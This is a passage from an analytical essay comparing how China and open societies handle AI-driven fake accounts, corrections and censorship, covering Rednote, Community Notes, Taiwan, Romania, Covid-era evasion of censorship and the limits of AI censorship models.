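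By November, Rednote had shifted from judging single posts to judging accounts and groups of accounts. *小红书披露：超18万篇AI虚假笔记被处置 配合警方抓捕犯罪团伙6人* (2026), on the news site 中国宁波网 (China Ningbo Net), quotes Liu Xing, who is in charge of AI governance at Rednote, on the change. One operator may control dozens of accounts, or more than a hundred, that send each other readers, and any one of their posts may look harmless. Rednote therefore looks for machine-like posting times, links between accounts, near-identical content and users who avoid declaring AI. These signals would be just as useful to a platform without real-name registration.

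Liu also concedes that banning is the most a platform can do by itself, and that banned operators can open new accounts and start again. If each ban used up a scarce identity, operators would run out. They don't, so identities must be easy to replace.

### Rented and stolen identities

Some of the supply is legal because Chinese rules let one person hold up to five mobile numbers with each phone company, so a customer of the three largest companies can hold 15. If a platform accepts one account per number, an operator with 100 accounts needs numbers from seven people. Rednote's 800,000 AI-run accounts would need numbers from about 53,000 people, or one in every 26,000 Chinese citizens. Platforms can tighten this by limiting accounts per person instead of per number, but this annoys people who have good reasons for a second account.

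The rest comes from a market in which students, pensioners and people short of money rent or sell their SIM cards and accounts, and online services lend out phone numbers just long enough to receive a verification code. China banned the sale, rental and lending of SIM cards and internet accounts in its 2022 law against telecom fraud, but the trade continues. An August notice from Rednote, republished by Beijing Daily (2026), lists accounts that posted tutorials on registering accounts in bulk with AI tools and running them as a network.

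Stolen identities are harder to use because the thief has to defeat the face scan, but it can be done. In 2021 prosecutors in Shanghai described how two people had bought strangers' photographs and ID numbers, animated the faces, and fed the videos to a tax system's face check to issue fake invoices. Generative AI has since made animating a face much easier, so synthetic content now threatens the identity checks meant to control it.

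Loyal supporters may lend their accounts without pay. After 2016, a South Korean blogger known as Druking used more than 2,000 accounts on the portal Naver, many of them from members of his online group, to push selected political comments up the rankings.

Legal Daily acknowledges that some accounts have a real name but the wrong person behind them, and says that several Chinese platforms have added the network ID to their security checks to help with this. It also reports that strict registration has greatly reduced ticket touting at the National Museum, where touts used to take tickets as soon as they went on sale. A borrowed name is of little use to museum visitors because they have to turn up in person, but people can post comments without doing so. A platform could require a new face scan every week, so that an operator with 100 rented accounts would need 100 people on call. Ordinary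 users would have to do the same scans, and each scan would make them easier for the state to track. Malaysia's plan to check users' ages against government documents would face the same trade-off if it relied on a single check at registration.

### Proving personhood without a name

Cryptographers have proposed a way to keep the scarcity of real-name registration while dropping the name. They call it a proof of personhood, or personhood credential. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. It then signs a secret number *k* on her phone without learning what *k* is. When she joins a website, the phone computes a tag

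*t* = *H*(*k*, site)

where *H* is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The phone also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a properly signed secret produced the tag without revealing the secret.

A person always gets the same tag on a given website, so the site can refuse them a second account, and a ban lasts even if they change their phone number. They get a different tag on another website, so the two sites cannot tell that the tags belong to the same person, and the issuer cannot work out where they have posted. A worker could therefore report her factory's waste without giving her employer a name to find. The credential limits fake accounts without making truthful people easier to punish, but for the same reason it does nothing to deter people from lying.

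People can sell or lend these credentials, which is also a major weakness of the Chinese system. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues such credentials after scanning a person's irises. In 2023, before World's public launch, news reports described buyers in China paying $30 or less for accounts verified by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. At $30 each, a network of 4,000 accounts would cost $120,000. A government running an influence campaign could afford that, but someone farming clicks for a few yuan a day could not. Credentials should therefore work better against junk than against state propaganda. Holders can also pass their credentials to AI agents, as Rednote's users do with their accounts.

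Checking that nobody enrols twice gets harder as the system grows. If the scanner wrongly matches two different people with probability *q*, and *N* people have already enrolled, it wrongly rejects a newcomer with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With *q* at one in a billion, that is 1% when ten million people have enrolled and about 10% when a hundred million have. World uses irises because they differ far more from person to person than faces do. But the scans have alarmed data protection authorities, and Spain and Kenya are among the countries that have ordered it to stop. People who lose their phones need a way to recover their credentials, and a thief can try to use it too.

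A government that issues credentials could also sign them for 10,000 citizens who do not exist and give them to its propagandists, and the mathematics that hides honest users would hide the fraud equally well. It could refuse credentials to its critics too. Having several independent issuers reduces both dangers. With five issuers, each person could have five accounts, but that is still far fewer than a bot farm needs.

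An open country could make the credential optional. Websites would mark the accounts of verified people, and everyone else would keep the right to post without the mark. But platforms would have good commercial reasons to rank marked accounts higher, and if they did, people whom the issuers had refused would lose most of their audience.

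## Can open societies correct falsehoods without a censor?

People still tell lies under their own names, and officials in an open country can delete few of those lies. The alternative is to publish corrections and hope that enough people see them in time. Ordinary users, professional fact-checkers and government ministries all write corrections, and the best data is on those written by users.

### How Community Notes picks a note

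X runs the largest such system, Community Notes. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and software determines which ones everybody sees. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win, so the software selects notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the software predicts each one as

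rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *w*

Here *m* is a baseline for all ratings, *g* is how generous this rater usually is, and *h* is how helpful the note is to people of every viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint *v* by the note's viewpoint *w*. Every hour, the software finds the values that best fit all past ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. Even so, a rater's *v* closely tracks political ideology, with negative numbers on the left (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). X displays a note if *h* is at least 0.40, *w* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

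Two hypothetical notes have 40 ratings each. Every rater is equally generous (*g* = 0), the baseline is 0.2, and *v* is −1 for raters on the left and 1 for raters on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 14 of 20 | 27 of 30 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 14 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 70% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint, *w* | 0 | −0.4 |
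| Note's helpfulness, *h* | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two notes are equally popular, but Note B's support comes from one side. The model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for its left-leaning raters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the others, which matches their ratings. The viewpoint term accounts for the partisan support, and the remaining score is too low for the note to be displayed.

The software also pulls every note's *h* towards zero, as if each note started with about nine ratings worth zero. A note with *k* ratings keeps only *k* / (*k* + 8.97) of its score. Note A's 0.5 becomes 0.41 with 40 ratings, so X shows it, but with 20 ratings it would be 0.35, too low to show. A note with a score of 0.5 before this adjustment needs 36 ratings to appear, however good its sources are.

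This guards against a handful of friends voting a note through, but it holds back many good notes. Laprevotte found that a third of the 529,847 notes that failed only on *h* would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in that third received no further ratings that counted after their first day. He proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added about 36,000 to those on display but missed a quarter of the ones X had chosen.

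### What a note does to a post

The best estimate of a note's effect comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023, each with at least one proposed note, and checked their reposts, likes and views every five minutes. They compared each post that received a visible note with a group of posts whose notes never appeared, weighted so that the group's spread matched the post's until the note became visible.

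Once a note appeared on a post, reposts fell by 46.1% and views by 13.5%. Over the post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%, because most people had seen the post before the note appeared. The ratio of the two reductions in views implies that about 59% of a post's views came before its note.

Only 16.9% of the posts received a visible note. If those posts would otherwise have drawn as many views as the rest, then of every 1,000 potential views, about 831 fall on posts that never get a note and another 100 on noted posts before the note appears. The note prevents nine views and accompanies the other 60. So 93% of the views happen without any correction. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since popular posts attract more raters, but it would have to be much lower for notes to be the main protection against falsehood.

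Later coverage figures are no better. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one. Before the 2026 midterms, the rating company NewsGuard examined posts on X that made false election claims and found that 93.1% had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, implying a sample of about 188.

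Estimates of the delay vary with the interval measured. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reach a verdict. Laprevotte puts the average time from post to visible note at 26 hours, though a few very slow notes can raise an average considerably.

### Notes written by machines

Since September 2025, X has let outside programmers run AI systems that propose notes, which human volunteers then rate like any others. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, X's parent company, and built the busiest AI writer. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes X displayed and was first to propose a note on 60%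 of the posts where it competed with another writer.

Whether AI writes better notes than people depends on the comparison. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. But Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with those people wrote on the same posts. X displayed 18.02% of the human notes and 13.07% of the AI ones.

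Human writers had a head start, though, because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had asked for a note. Where both kinds of writer covered a post, 66% of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI notes on average, but this preference was weaker towards the extremes, especially on the right.

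It also nearly vanished on posts about AI-generated content. A note-writer can look up a claim about a vaccine, but a newly made fake has no existing source to refute it. People may do better by pooling what they notice. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum whose members argue over whether a picture or video is real, though any advantage from doing so may not last.

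More proposed notes do not bring a matching increase in human ratings. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that proposed notes rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 while ratings per note fell by 35%, so total ratings grew by only about 3%. X's AI writer conserves ratings partly by deleting its own notes when early ratings look poor. It used 22% of all ratings to produce 52% of displayed notes, and that efficiency probably explains much of the recent growth.

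This leaves one company writing half of the corrections on its own network. Human raters still decide which ones appear, and X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check for favouritism. But NewsGuard found false midterm claims that had no notes, and X's owner, Elon Musk, had posted at least four of them.

### When the raters cannot agree

Election claims are hard to correct in any system that needs agreement across parties. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built an AI note-writer for the midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), she describes a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral race. It began when an influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press's website while the agency was updating its totals. The agency, the governor and law enforcement all disputed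 the claim. People and machines both submitted notes, but none passed the rating.

The agreement rule therefore works worst on the subjects where a false claim can do the most political damage. Relaxing it would allow more true notes about such claims, but also more partisan ones, and readers might then stop trusting notes in general.

Meta's version shows what looser notes may look like. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with notes. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Facebook, Instagram and Threads displayed in the month before the vote. About a quarter concerned politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta used to exempt from fact-checking, but many others gave opinions or unnecessary background. Meta displays about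 240 notes a day across the three platforms, so most false posts there cannot have one.

Attackers can also manipulate a rating system. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes off the site, and other work showing that accounts can fake cross-party agreement to get a note published. Cheap AI-run accounts make both attacks easier.

Correcting people with notes also does not make their later posts less misleading. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) tracked 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a correction, and compared them with similar accounts whose notes were never shown. On average, corrected users posted as much as before and were just as misleading. The quarter who had been most misleading posted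 10.2% more. Misleading users have some reason to continue, since Science Feedback found that unreliable accounts on X get about ten times as many interactions per follower as reliable ones, and that their audiences grow about 3.5 times as fast.

### Professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checks work when people read them. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain (*The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, 2021). The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the falsehood alone had raised belief by less than 0.07 points. The results varied little between countries, which suggests that corrections can also work outside rich countries.

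People can accept a correction without changing whom they support. In American experiments on Donald Trump's statements, his supporters came to believe the corrected facts but liked him as much as before.

Getting fact-checks to people is difficult. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterms in which the median professional check came out four days after the false story appeared. Social media companies once paid fact-checkers and attached their work to posts, which funded the checks and helped them reach more people. Meta ended that arrangement in the United States in 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had led to "too much censorship". In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds, considers notes an inadequate replacement.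 Google stopped highlighting fact-checks in its search results in 2025, and cuts to American foreign aid that year reduced funding for newsrooms in poorer countries that had relied on grants.

AI could help the remaining fact-checkers to spot repeated claims and draft replies, but it is much less useful for finding out what happened. DiResta found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her bot has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes what an official has already said. Someone still has to ring the election office and ask about the ballots in the video. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on well-known falsehoods are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. If the professionals go out of business, the volunteers and bots will have fewer sources to cite.

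Online corrections may also miss people who hear a falsehood offline. Schroeder and colleagues note that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and that radio and conversation carry online stories to everyone else. They expect the correction not to be passed on, although they did not measure this.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is a hard test for an open society. Experts have for years rated it among the places that foreign governments target most with false information, nearly all of it from China. It has responded mainly by correcting rumours quickly. Ministries try to reply within hours, with a short text and pictures that people will want to forward. In 2020, a rumour that mask production would use up the material for toilet paper set off panic buying. The premier responded by publishing a cartoon of himself wiggling his bottom,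 with the message that everyone has only one.

Volunteers check private messages that officials cannot see. Cofacts, which civic-minded programmers started in 2016, is a chatbot on LINE, Taiwan's most popular messaging app. A user forwards a suspicious message, and the bot searches a public database for an existing answer. If it finds none, the message joins a queue for volunteers. No platform has to read anyone's conversations, because the recipients send in the messages themselves. Zhao and Naaman compared Cofacts with two professional services in Taiwan. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, the Cofacts community is faster and tends to build on professional checks when a falsehood is common.

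Taiwan's government has less power to remove content than China's, though that power has grown. Since 2023, a candidate who suspects a deepfake of herself can ask the police to examine it, and platforms must then take it down within two days. The government shelved a much broader bill on platforms in 2022 after a public outcry. In December 2025, however, it cited fraud when it ordered a one-year block of the entire Rednote network, rather than just the fraudulent posts.

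A practical reason to keep such powers small is that censorship may make facts harder to check. In *Cooperative Dynamics of Censorship, Misinformation, and Influence Operations*, Hakami, Feng and Carbunar (2025) surveyed 384 people who had experienced censorship and false information in countries including China, Iran, Venezuela and the United States. More than 79% agreed that censorship makes it harder to check whether something is true. These are perceptions, but they are informed by experience.

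Evidence from Taiwan's elections is more limited than its reputation suggests. Before the January 2024 presidential election, videos spread across several platforms in which AI-generated presenters read out a book smearing the outgoing president. On polling day, a group that Microsoft linked to China posted audio, probably made with a cloned voice, of Terry Gou, a billionaire who had left the race, endorsing another candidate. According to Microsoft, YouTube removed it before many people had heard it. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing liked least, won.

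That victory is weak evidence that the defences worked, as he might have won without them. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 1.33 million pieces of "controversial information" in 2023 and 2.16 million in 2024, but these counts do not measure how many voters believed any of it or changed their minds after a ministry replied. The local elections of 28 November 2026 are too recent for a careful study of either question. The widespread view that Taiwan's quick replies defeated the campaign is plausible but so far unproven.

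Taiwan has an offline advantage in correcting falsehoods about its elections. Poll workers count paper ballots in public, holding up each one and reading it aloud, and anyone may watch and film. When clips alleging fraud circulated after the 2024 vote, fact-checkers could explain a procedure that thousands of ordinary people had seen.

### How much is just Finland being Finland?

Finland regularly comes first in the Media Literacy Index, a European ranking by the Open Society Institute in Sofia, and its schools get much of the credit. They teach children to question sources from an early age and across many subjects. But the index combines press freedom, school test results, university attendance, trust in other people and online participation, and does not test whether people can spot falsehoods. A well-educated, trusting country with a free press will therefore rank near the top.

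In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, about two-thirds of Finns said they trusted most news most of the time, the highest share of any country it covered. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, costs roughly €100 per person a year, while American federal support for public broadcasting came to less than $2 per person even before Congress cancelled it in 2025. Finns who doubt a clip can check it against news sources they trust. Their language also protects them because few foreign propagandists know it, though machine translation has weakened that protection.

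Wealth, trust, schooling and public broadcasting tend to come together in the Nordic countries, so nobody can tell from Finland alone which of them matters. Comparisons with other countries help a little. The United States is richer than Finland, but Americans trust their news far less, so wealth alone is not enough. Taiwan has a strong civic response to falsehood, although only about three in ten people there trust the news. Porter and Wood's experiments suggest that a correction persuades people in Nigeria about as well as in Britain.

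Money and trust seem to help corrections reach people, by providing a newsroom that can check a claim the same day and an audience that already listens to it. A country without a broadcaster like Finland's could copy Cofacts cheaply, since volunteers run it, and could count its ballots in public, but it could not build sixty years' worth of trust before the next election.

### Romania cancels a vote

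On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence documents describing some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and undisclosed payments to people who promoted Georgescu. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, just before the run-off, in which Romanians abroad were already voting.

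The court found that the campaign had undeclared funding and that somebody had used digital technologies and artificial intelligence without transparency. The published evidence is about coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation system. It does not show that an AI-made video misled a significant number of voters, although the case often appears in lists of elections that AI disrupted. Software may well have run some of the accounts, which would make them automated synthetic content, but the documents did not establish how many.

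None of the correction methods in this section would have helped much. Notes and fact-checks work by refuting false statements, but here voters were misled about who was paying and how popular the candidate was. Voters could have discounted the videos if TikTok had marked them as paid campaign material, as Romanian law required. The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok under the Digital Services Act eleven days after the annulment.

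Cancelling the vote threw out more than nine million ballots, most of them cast by people who had not voted for Georgescu. Officials later barred him from the repeat election. In May 2025 another nationalist, George Simion, won the new first round with 41%, almost twice Georgescu's share, but lost the run-off to the mayor of Bucharest, Nicușor Dan. Demand for a nationalist evidently did not depend on the TikTok network. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, and should not base such a decision solely on classified intelligence, which voters cannot check.

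## Which environment holds up better in a crisis?

Romania's judges took twelve days to decide what to do about the TikTok campaign, but people caught in an earthquake or an epidemic have much less time to work out what is true.

Critics of central control believe that it does worst in a crisis (the brittleness claim). In ordinary times, they argue, a controlled environment looks calm because people keep their complaints to themselves, but a shock exposes what officials and citizens have not been telling each other. On this view, officials hear warnings late, people stop believing official denials, and sudden blocking drives users to tools that evade censorship. The claim is about what the public knows, since a government can survive a crisis that leaves its citizens badly informed.

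### Warnings that arrive late

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private WeChat group that several patients had SARS. The police reprimanded him a few days later. The patients actually had what we now call Covid-19, but he was right about the danger. A censor or fact-checker who judged his message strictly on accuracy would have marked it false. At the end of January, an article from China's Supreme People's Court conceded that people might have been better off believing such a "rumour" and wearing masks.

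*Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China* tracks a random sample of Weibo users and finds that they paid little attention to the outbreak in the three weeks before 20 January 2020, when the government first openly admitted that the virus passed between people. Attention then rose quickly and stayed high. So the controlled environment could spread a warning fast once the government wanted it to.

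If infections double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by

2^(*d* / *T*)

If infections double every seven days, they grow eightfold in the 21 days between Li's message and the official admission. Senior officials knew of the outbreak by early January and chose to say little, so censorship of citizens did not cause the whole delay.

Even leaders who are willing to act may learn of a crisis late. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that Chinese local officials have to meet stability targets, which gives them a reason to underreport trouble. Suppose a warning has to pass from village to county, city, province and Beijing, and officials forward it with probability 0.7 at each of the four steps. It would reach Beijing with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. A local reporter who is free to publish the warning can bypass all four steps. Software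 that scans official reports does not help, because it relies on the numbers the officials sent.

Later events fit the brittleness claim less well. Free newspapers in Italy and the United States could report China's announcement of 20 January, but both countries largely failed to act on the warning over the following month. By mid-December 2020 China had reported about 4,500 Covid deaths, compared with more than 1.6 million worldwide. The Chinese figure is probably too low, but no plausible correction would make China's first year look like Italy's.

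### Denials that nobody can check

In 2026 an internet user surnamed Shu used AI to make a video of a factory in Hubei province producing toxic artificial rice. The police punished him, according to Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). Viewers had some reason to take the video seriously, because in 2008 the dairy company Sanlu and local officials knew for weeks before the public did that its baby milk contained the industrial chemical melamine, and about 300,000 children fell ill.

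How much a denial should reassure people depends on how often officials deny things that are true. Let *π* be the chance that a rumour is true before anyone responds. Suppose officials deny every false rumour, and deny a true one with probability *d*. After a denial, the chance that the rumour is true is

(*π* × *d*) / (*π* × *d* + 1 − *π*)

If people initially give a rumour a 30% chance of being true (*π* = 0.3), and officials deny every false rumour but only one true rumour in ten, a denial cuts that chance to 4%. If officials deny nine true rumours in ten, it falls only to 28%, so people learn almost nothing from the denial. Even an honest denial then does little to stop a false rumour, and a parent who hears that rice is unsafe may reasonably stop buying it.

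The Chinese word for rumour, *yaoyan*, makes this worse. *What do we believe in?*, a paper on rumours during the pandemic, explains that the word can mean unconfirmed gossip as well as false gossip. Ancient rulers had officials collect such talk as a guide to public opinion, but today the government's slogan tells people not to create, believe or spread it. When the police announce that they have punished a rumour-monger, the public cannot tell whether he invented a story or reported one before it was confirmed.

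There is little evidence, though, that distrust of officials makes people believe more rumours. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, people in China used text messages and the internet to check what the mass media told them. This is a sensible response to doubt and does not necessarily lead people to believe false things.

Mostly positive posts on a controlled platform don't guarantee that the public is convinced. *A cross-sectional survey of false beliefs about COVID-19* cites an analysis of 1.75 million Weibo messages about Covid vaccines from 2020, in which positive posts outnumbered negative ones. Yet in late November 2022 only about 40% of Chinese people over 80 had received a booster. Doctors' caution about vaccinating frail patients explains part of the low uptake, so it is at most suggestive evidence that people were unconvinced.

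### Blocking that teaches evasion

On 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. Users on the mainland could still reach it through a VPN, but most had never needed one. After the block, any post tagged with a mainland location must have come through a VPN, so researchers could watch people learn to evade the censor.

"How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information" examines China's block of Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests. In its sample of 419,279 geotagged posts, the average number of daily users fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 afterwards, or 53% of the earlier figure. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth in the Chinese iPhone download rankings. New Twitter accounts in mainland China increased more than sixfold that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Twitter use did not jump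 in Hong Kong, which suggests that the block, rather than news of the protests, caused the rise on the mainland.

The newcomers were not dissidents, and almost 80% of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers or sports figures. But the same tool also gave them access to everything else that was blocked. Censored Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, received about 160,000 more views than in the preceding week. Researchers call this a gateway effect. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many people who had joined Twitter in the week of the block discussed his death as normal sign-up numbers would predict. Because about six times the usual number had joined that week, each newcomer was only about half as likely as an ordinary new user to discuss it.

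A gateway effect occurs only when a block is sudden, the service has no good substitute and people run little risk of punishment for evading the block. Governments can avoid those conditions. China slowed Google down for four years before blocking it completely, and from November 2014 it made VPNs harder to use. The Instagram block also achieved its direct aim, because nearly half the users left and fewer people saw pictures of police firing tear gas.

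Covid produced a similar effect without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues counted Twitter users who posted in Chinese with a mainland location tag (*COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, 2022). The number rose 1.4-fold immediately after the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January 2020 and later settled 10% above its old level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, it doubled and was still double a month later. Chinese citizen journalists and political bloggers gained about 54,000 more mainland followers than expected from the normal trend, and nearly nine in ten of those who followed such accounts still did a year later.

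Chang and colleagues compared Wikipedia in five languages to test whether every lockdown has this effect. The table shows how views of two kinds of page changed during each lockdown, relative to the rest of Wikipedia in that language. A value of 1.00 means no difference.

| Wikipedia language | Pages on current leaders | Pages on past leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.86 | 1.42 |
| Italian | 3.29 | 1.17 |
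| German | 2.36 | 1.21 |
| Russian | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| Persian | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On Wikipedia, Italians and Germans mostly looked up the people in charge of the emergency. Chinese readers also looked up Mao Zedong and his successors, and views of pages that censors had once blocked individually rose by 15%. Iran and Russia were also authoritarian but did not block Wikipedia, so their readers had no forbidden history to catch up on. Wikipedia's counts do not record the reader's country, so the Chinese figures include readers in Taiwan and elsewhere, which probably obscures the effect.

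Chang and colleagues roughly estimate that the crisis brought only 320,000 new users to Twitter, about one in 2,800 of China's internet users at the time. They do not know whether the experience turned people against the government, since the same platforms carried plenty of bad news about how democracies were coping.

### The students who did not look

An experiment on Chinese censorship found that most of the students who took part had little interest in getting past it. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group free software for bypassing the firewall for 18 months and recorded which foreign sites the group visited. Nearly half never used the software, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked news sites. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China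 Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, puts the share who used the tool to read foreign news at under 5%.

Some of the students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash prizes. Their reading of the *New York Times* Chinese site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. They also became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and reported 21% less trust in the government. They had stayed away because they underestimated the value of what they would find, not because of fear or a settled lack of interest.

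This is evidence against the brittleness claim, because censorship is unlikely to collapse soon if students don't use a way around it when they are given one. News also spread poorly between students. When a student who read foreign news learned of a censored event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. With three roommates, each reader informs about 0.38 other people. If those people pass the news on at the same rate, one reader leads to only 1.6 informed people, including the reader, before the story dies out. It would keep spreading only if each person had at least eight contacts as close as a roommate. In Chen and Yang's more careful model, giving many more students free access also fails to inform the student body.

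The same model also predicts that if every student received the encouragement as well as the software, enough would read and talk for the whole student population to become informed. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017, in fairly calm times. An epidemic can itself supply the encouragement, since frightened people want to know whether the official figures are right and talk to more than three others about it. The Covid data show that this happened, but only to a small minority. Neither result rules out a worse crisis that pushes far more people to get around the firewall, but nobody has yet observed one in China.

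### The digital dictator's dilemma

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that machine learning might turn dictators' habit of concentrating information from a handicap into an advantage. Eddie Yang, a political scientist now at Purdue University, tested a version of that idea. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the experiment, in which Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with the political-sensitivity model of an unnamed Chinese social media company.

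Yang calls the result the "digital dictator's dilemma". A censorship model learns from what people have written. Where repression is heavy, people avoid saying what they think or say it in code, so the model has few honest examples of dissent to learn from. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, accuracy falls as earlier censorship and repression increase, and it falls further in a crisis, when people start to say what they think.

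More data of the same kind barely helps. A model's average squared error is roughly

*b*² + *s*² / *n*

where *n* is the number of training posts, *s*² / *n* is the error from having too few, and *b* is the bias from learning on unrepresentative ones. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and a million posts leave the other term at 0.01, for a total of 0.05. Ten million posts reduce it only to 0.041. If an uprising doubles the bias to 0.4, because people suddenly write in ways the model has never seen, the error jumps to 0.17.

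Yang found that the censor could improve accuracy significantly by training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people discussed similar subjects freely. This reduces *b* in the formula. One commenter on Farrell's post compared this to the old joke that after communism conquered the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist so that they knew what goods cost.

People disagree about how well this workaround works. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that political talk on Weibo and WeChat has its own homophones and allusions, so foreign posts only partly fill the gap, and human censors still judge the ambiguous cases. Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist who wants this to be true, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors cannot collect their code words.

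Newer AI probably weakens the dilemma more than he allows. Today's language models learn from text from all over the world before any company adapts them to a task, so a censor who starts from one already has much of the foreign data. Such a model can also recognize a complaint even when the phrase did not appear in its training data. Yang's experiment tested an older kind of tool, so repeating it with current models would be more useful than further argument.

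Even a model that keeps its accuracy has trouble with volume. Suppose it scans a million posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Per million posts | Ordinary day | Day of unrest, 90% caught | Day of unrest, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive posts | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Caught | 90 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Missed | 10 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | about 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
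| Flags for people to check | about 10,000 | 99,000 | 69,000 |

On the day of unrest, reviewers have up to ten times as much to read. The less accurate model sends them fewer flags than the better one, so they would not be able to tell from the length of the queue that that model was missing more.

China came closest to this situation in late 2022. On 13 October a protester hung a banner on a Beijing bridge attacking lockdowns, censorship and dictatorship. Censors quickly removed pictures of it, as they did footage of striking workers at the electronics maker Foxconn, but protesters kept producing new material, according to *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023). In one case they circulated an article blurred to look as if it had already been censored. In November crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter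 to detect.

On 7 December Beijing announced the broadest easing of Covid restrictions since the start of the pandemic. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings "threshold whiplash". A government that fears missing real opponents flags more and more until it angers enough innocent people to provoke a backlash, and then it loosens abruptly. But economic strain was also pushing Beijing to reopen. The censors failed to stop the protests from spreading, but the government stayed in power and later detained some of the protesters.

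A commenter on Farrell's post objected more bluntly to Yang's theory. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly without machine learning, and relies on local officials and informants to learn what people think. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments also run private opinion polls and petition systems. If those channels work tolerably well, an inaccurate censorship model causes the party problems but doesn't threaten its rule.

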